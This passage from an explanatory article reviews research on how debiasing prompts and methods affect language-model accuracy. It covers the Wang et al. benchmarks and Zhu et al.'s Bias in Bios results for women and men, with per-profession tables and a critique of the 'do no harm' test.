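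The prompts had a much larger effect on the value questions than on the factual ones. A changed answer to a value question is not clearly a loss of accuracy, because the benchmark's creators chose the values that determine the correct answer. The smaller drop on factual questions is better evidence that debiasing prompts can make models less accurate. The exception to this drop was a benchmark about which religious groups could argue for asylum. Wang and colleagues suggest that the prompts made models more willing to choose one group instead of denying asylum to both.

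A model's difference awareness can fall without the model giving fewer correct answers overall. Suppose a model correctly answers 700 of the 1,000 questions with a real difference and 600 of the 1,000 without one. If a debiasing prompt changes these to 550 and 750, the model still answers 1,300 questions correctly. Its difference awareness falls from 0.70 to 0.55, and its contextual awareness rises from 0.64 to 0.69. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how often users ask each kind of question.

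Common bias tests would miss this loss. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 of them and found that 32 gave higher scores to models that treated groups the same. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two such tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. Across ten models from 2024, those with higher MMLU scores had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness, so greater capability alone may not fix the problem. The scores combine questions about gender, race, religion and other characteristics, so the size of the loss on gender questions is unknown.

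### Losses for women and men

Even if every test example involves gender, the average can hide who bears the loss. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, predicted people's professions from the biographies in Bias in Bios and reported results separately for women and men. They compared four methods, running each five times:

- Equality of opportunity adjusts the classifier so that it recognises women and men in the same profession equally often.
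- Decoupled classifiers are separate classifiers for women and men.
- The other two methods are CDA and INLP.

The gap is again the typical difference between the shares of women and men recognised in a profession.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Women recognised (%) | Men recognised (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.89 | 80.58 | 78.70 | 15.65 |
| Equality of opportunity | 72.81 | 73.35 | 71.41 | 11.98 |
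| Decoupled classifiers | 79.87 | 80.57 | 78.67 | 15.61 |
| CDA | 79.79 | 80.56 | 78.51 | 14.15 |
| INLP | 78.14 | 78.90 | 76.77 | 12.11 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that debiasing worsens performance for all groups, including those it is meant to protect. Average performance fell for both women and men with every method, but substantially only with equality of opportunity and INLP. CDA lowered the share of women recognised by 0.02 points and the share of men by 0.19 points, while reducing the gap by 1.5 points. Decoupled classifiers barely changed either the shares or the gap.

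INLP's loss of 1.75 points is also uncertain because the researchers used BERT to process the biographies for that method. If the original classifier used different features, some of the loss may come from the change in features rather than from debiasing.

The results for individual professions show how equality of opportunity narrowed the gap. Each cell gives the share of people recognised before and after debiasing.

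| Profession | Women (%) | Men (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 36.1 → 36.9 | 62.4 → 40.2 |
| Nurse | 80.5 → 69.9 | 70.4 → 69.9 |
| Software engineer | 68.0 → 72.9 | 72.2 → 51.8 |
| Psychologist | 65.3 → 48.4 | 62.3 → 73.7 |

Female surgeons gained less than a point, so the gap closed almost entirely because the classifier recognised fewer men. Among psychologists, a 3-point gap in favour of women became a 25-point gap in favour of men. The standard deviations over the five runs were below 3 points for all these figures, so ordinary variation between runs does not explain the largest changes.

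Debiasing can also help one group without hurting the other. With CDA, the share of female rappers recognised rose from 68.5% to 82.6%, while the share of male rappers stayed at about 84%.

INLP's results for single professions are much less certain. The share of female nurses recognised fell from 80.5% to 75.5%, but the standard deviation after debiasing was 8.5 points across five runs. That gives a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the 5-point drop could be due to chance.

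Zhu and colleagues propose a "do no harm" test for debiasing methods, applied to each profession. The group with the lower original score must do no worse than before, and the gap between women and men must shrink. None of the four methods passed in more than half of the professions. But a method with no real effect would often fail too. If the scores for women and men moved up or down at random by similar amounts, the method would pass in only about three in eight professions. A fairer test would allow for variation between runs and set a margin for the largest acceptable loss in each group.

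Debiasing for one group can also affect other groups. Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, trained models on Wikipedia text after removing stereotypical sentences, removing mentions of a group, or swapping references to groups. Stereotypes about the targeted group weakened, but stereotypes about others often grew stronger or reversed, and standard benchmarks frequently failed to detect the change. These results concern stereotyping and don't show whether the models also became less accurate on questions about the other groups.
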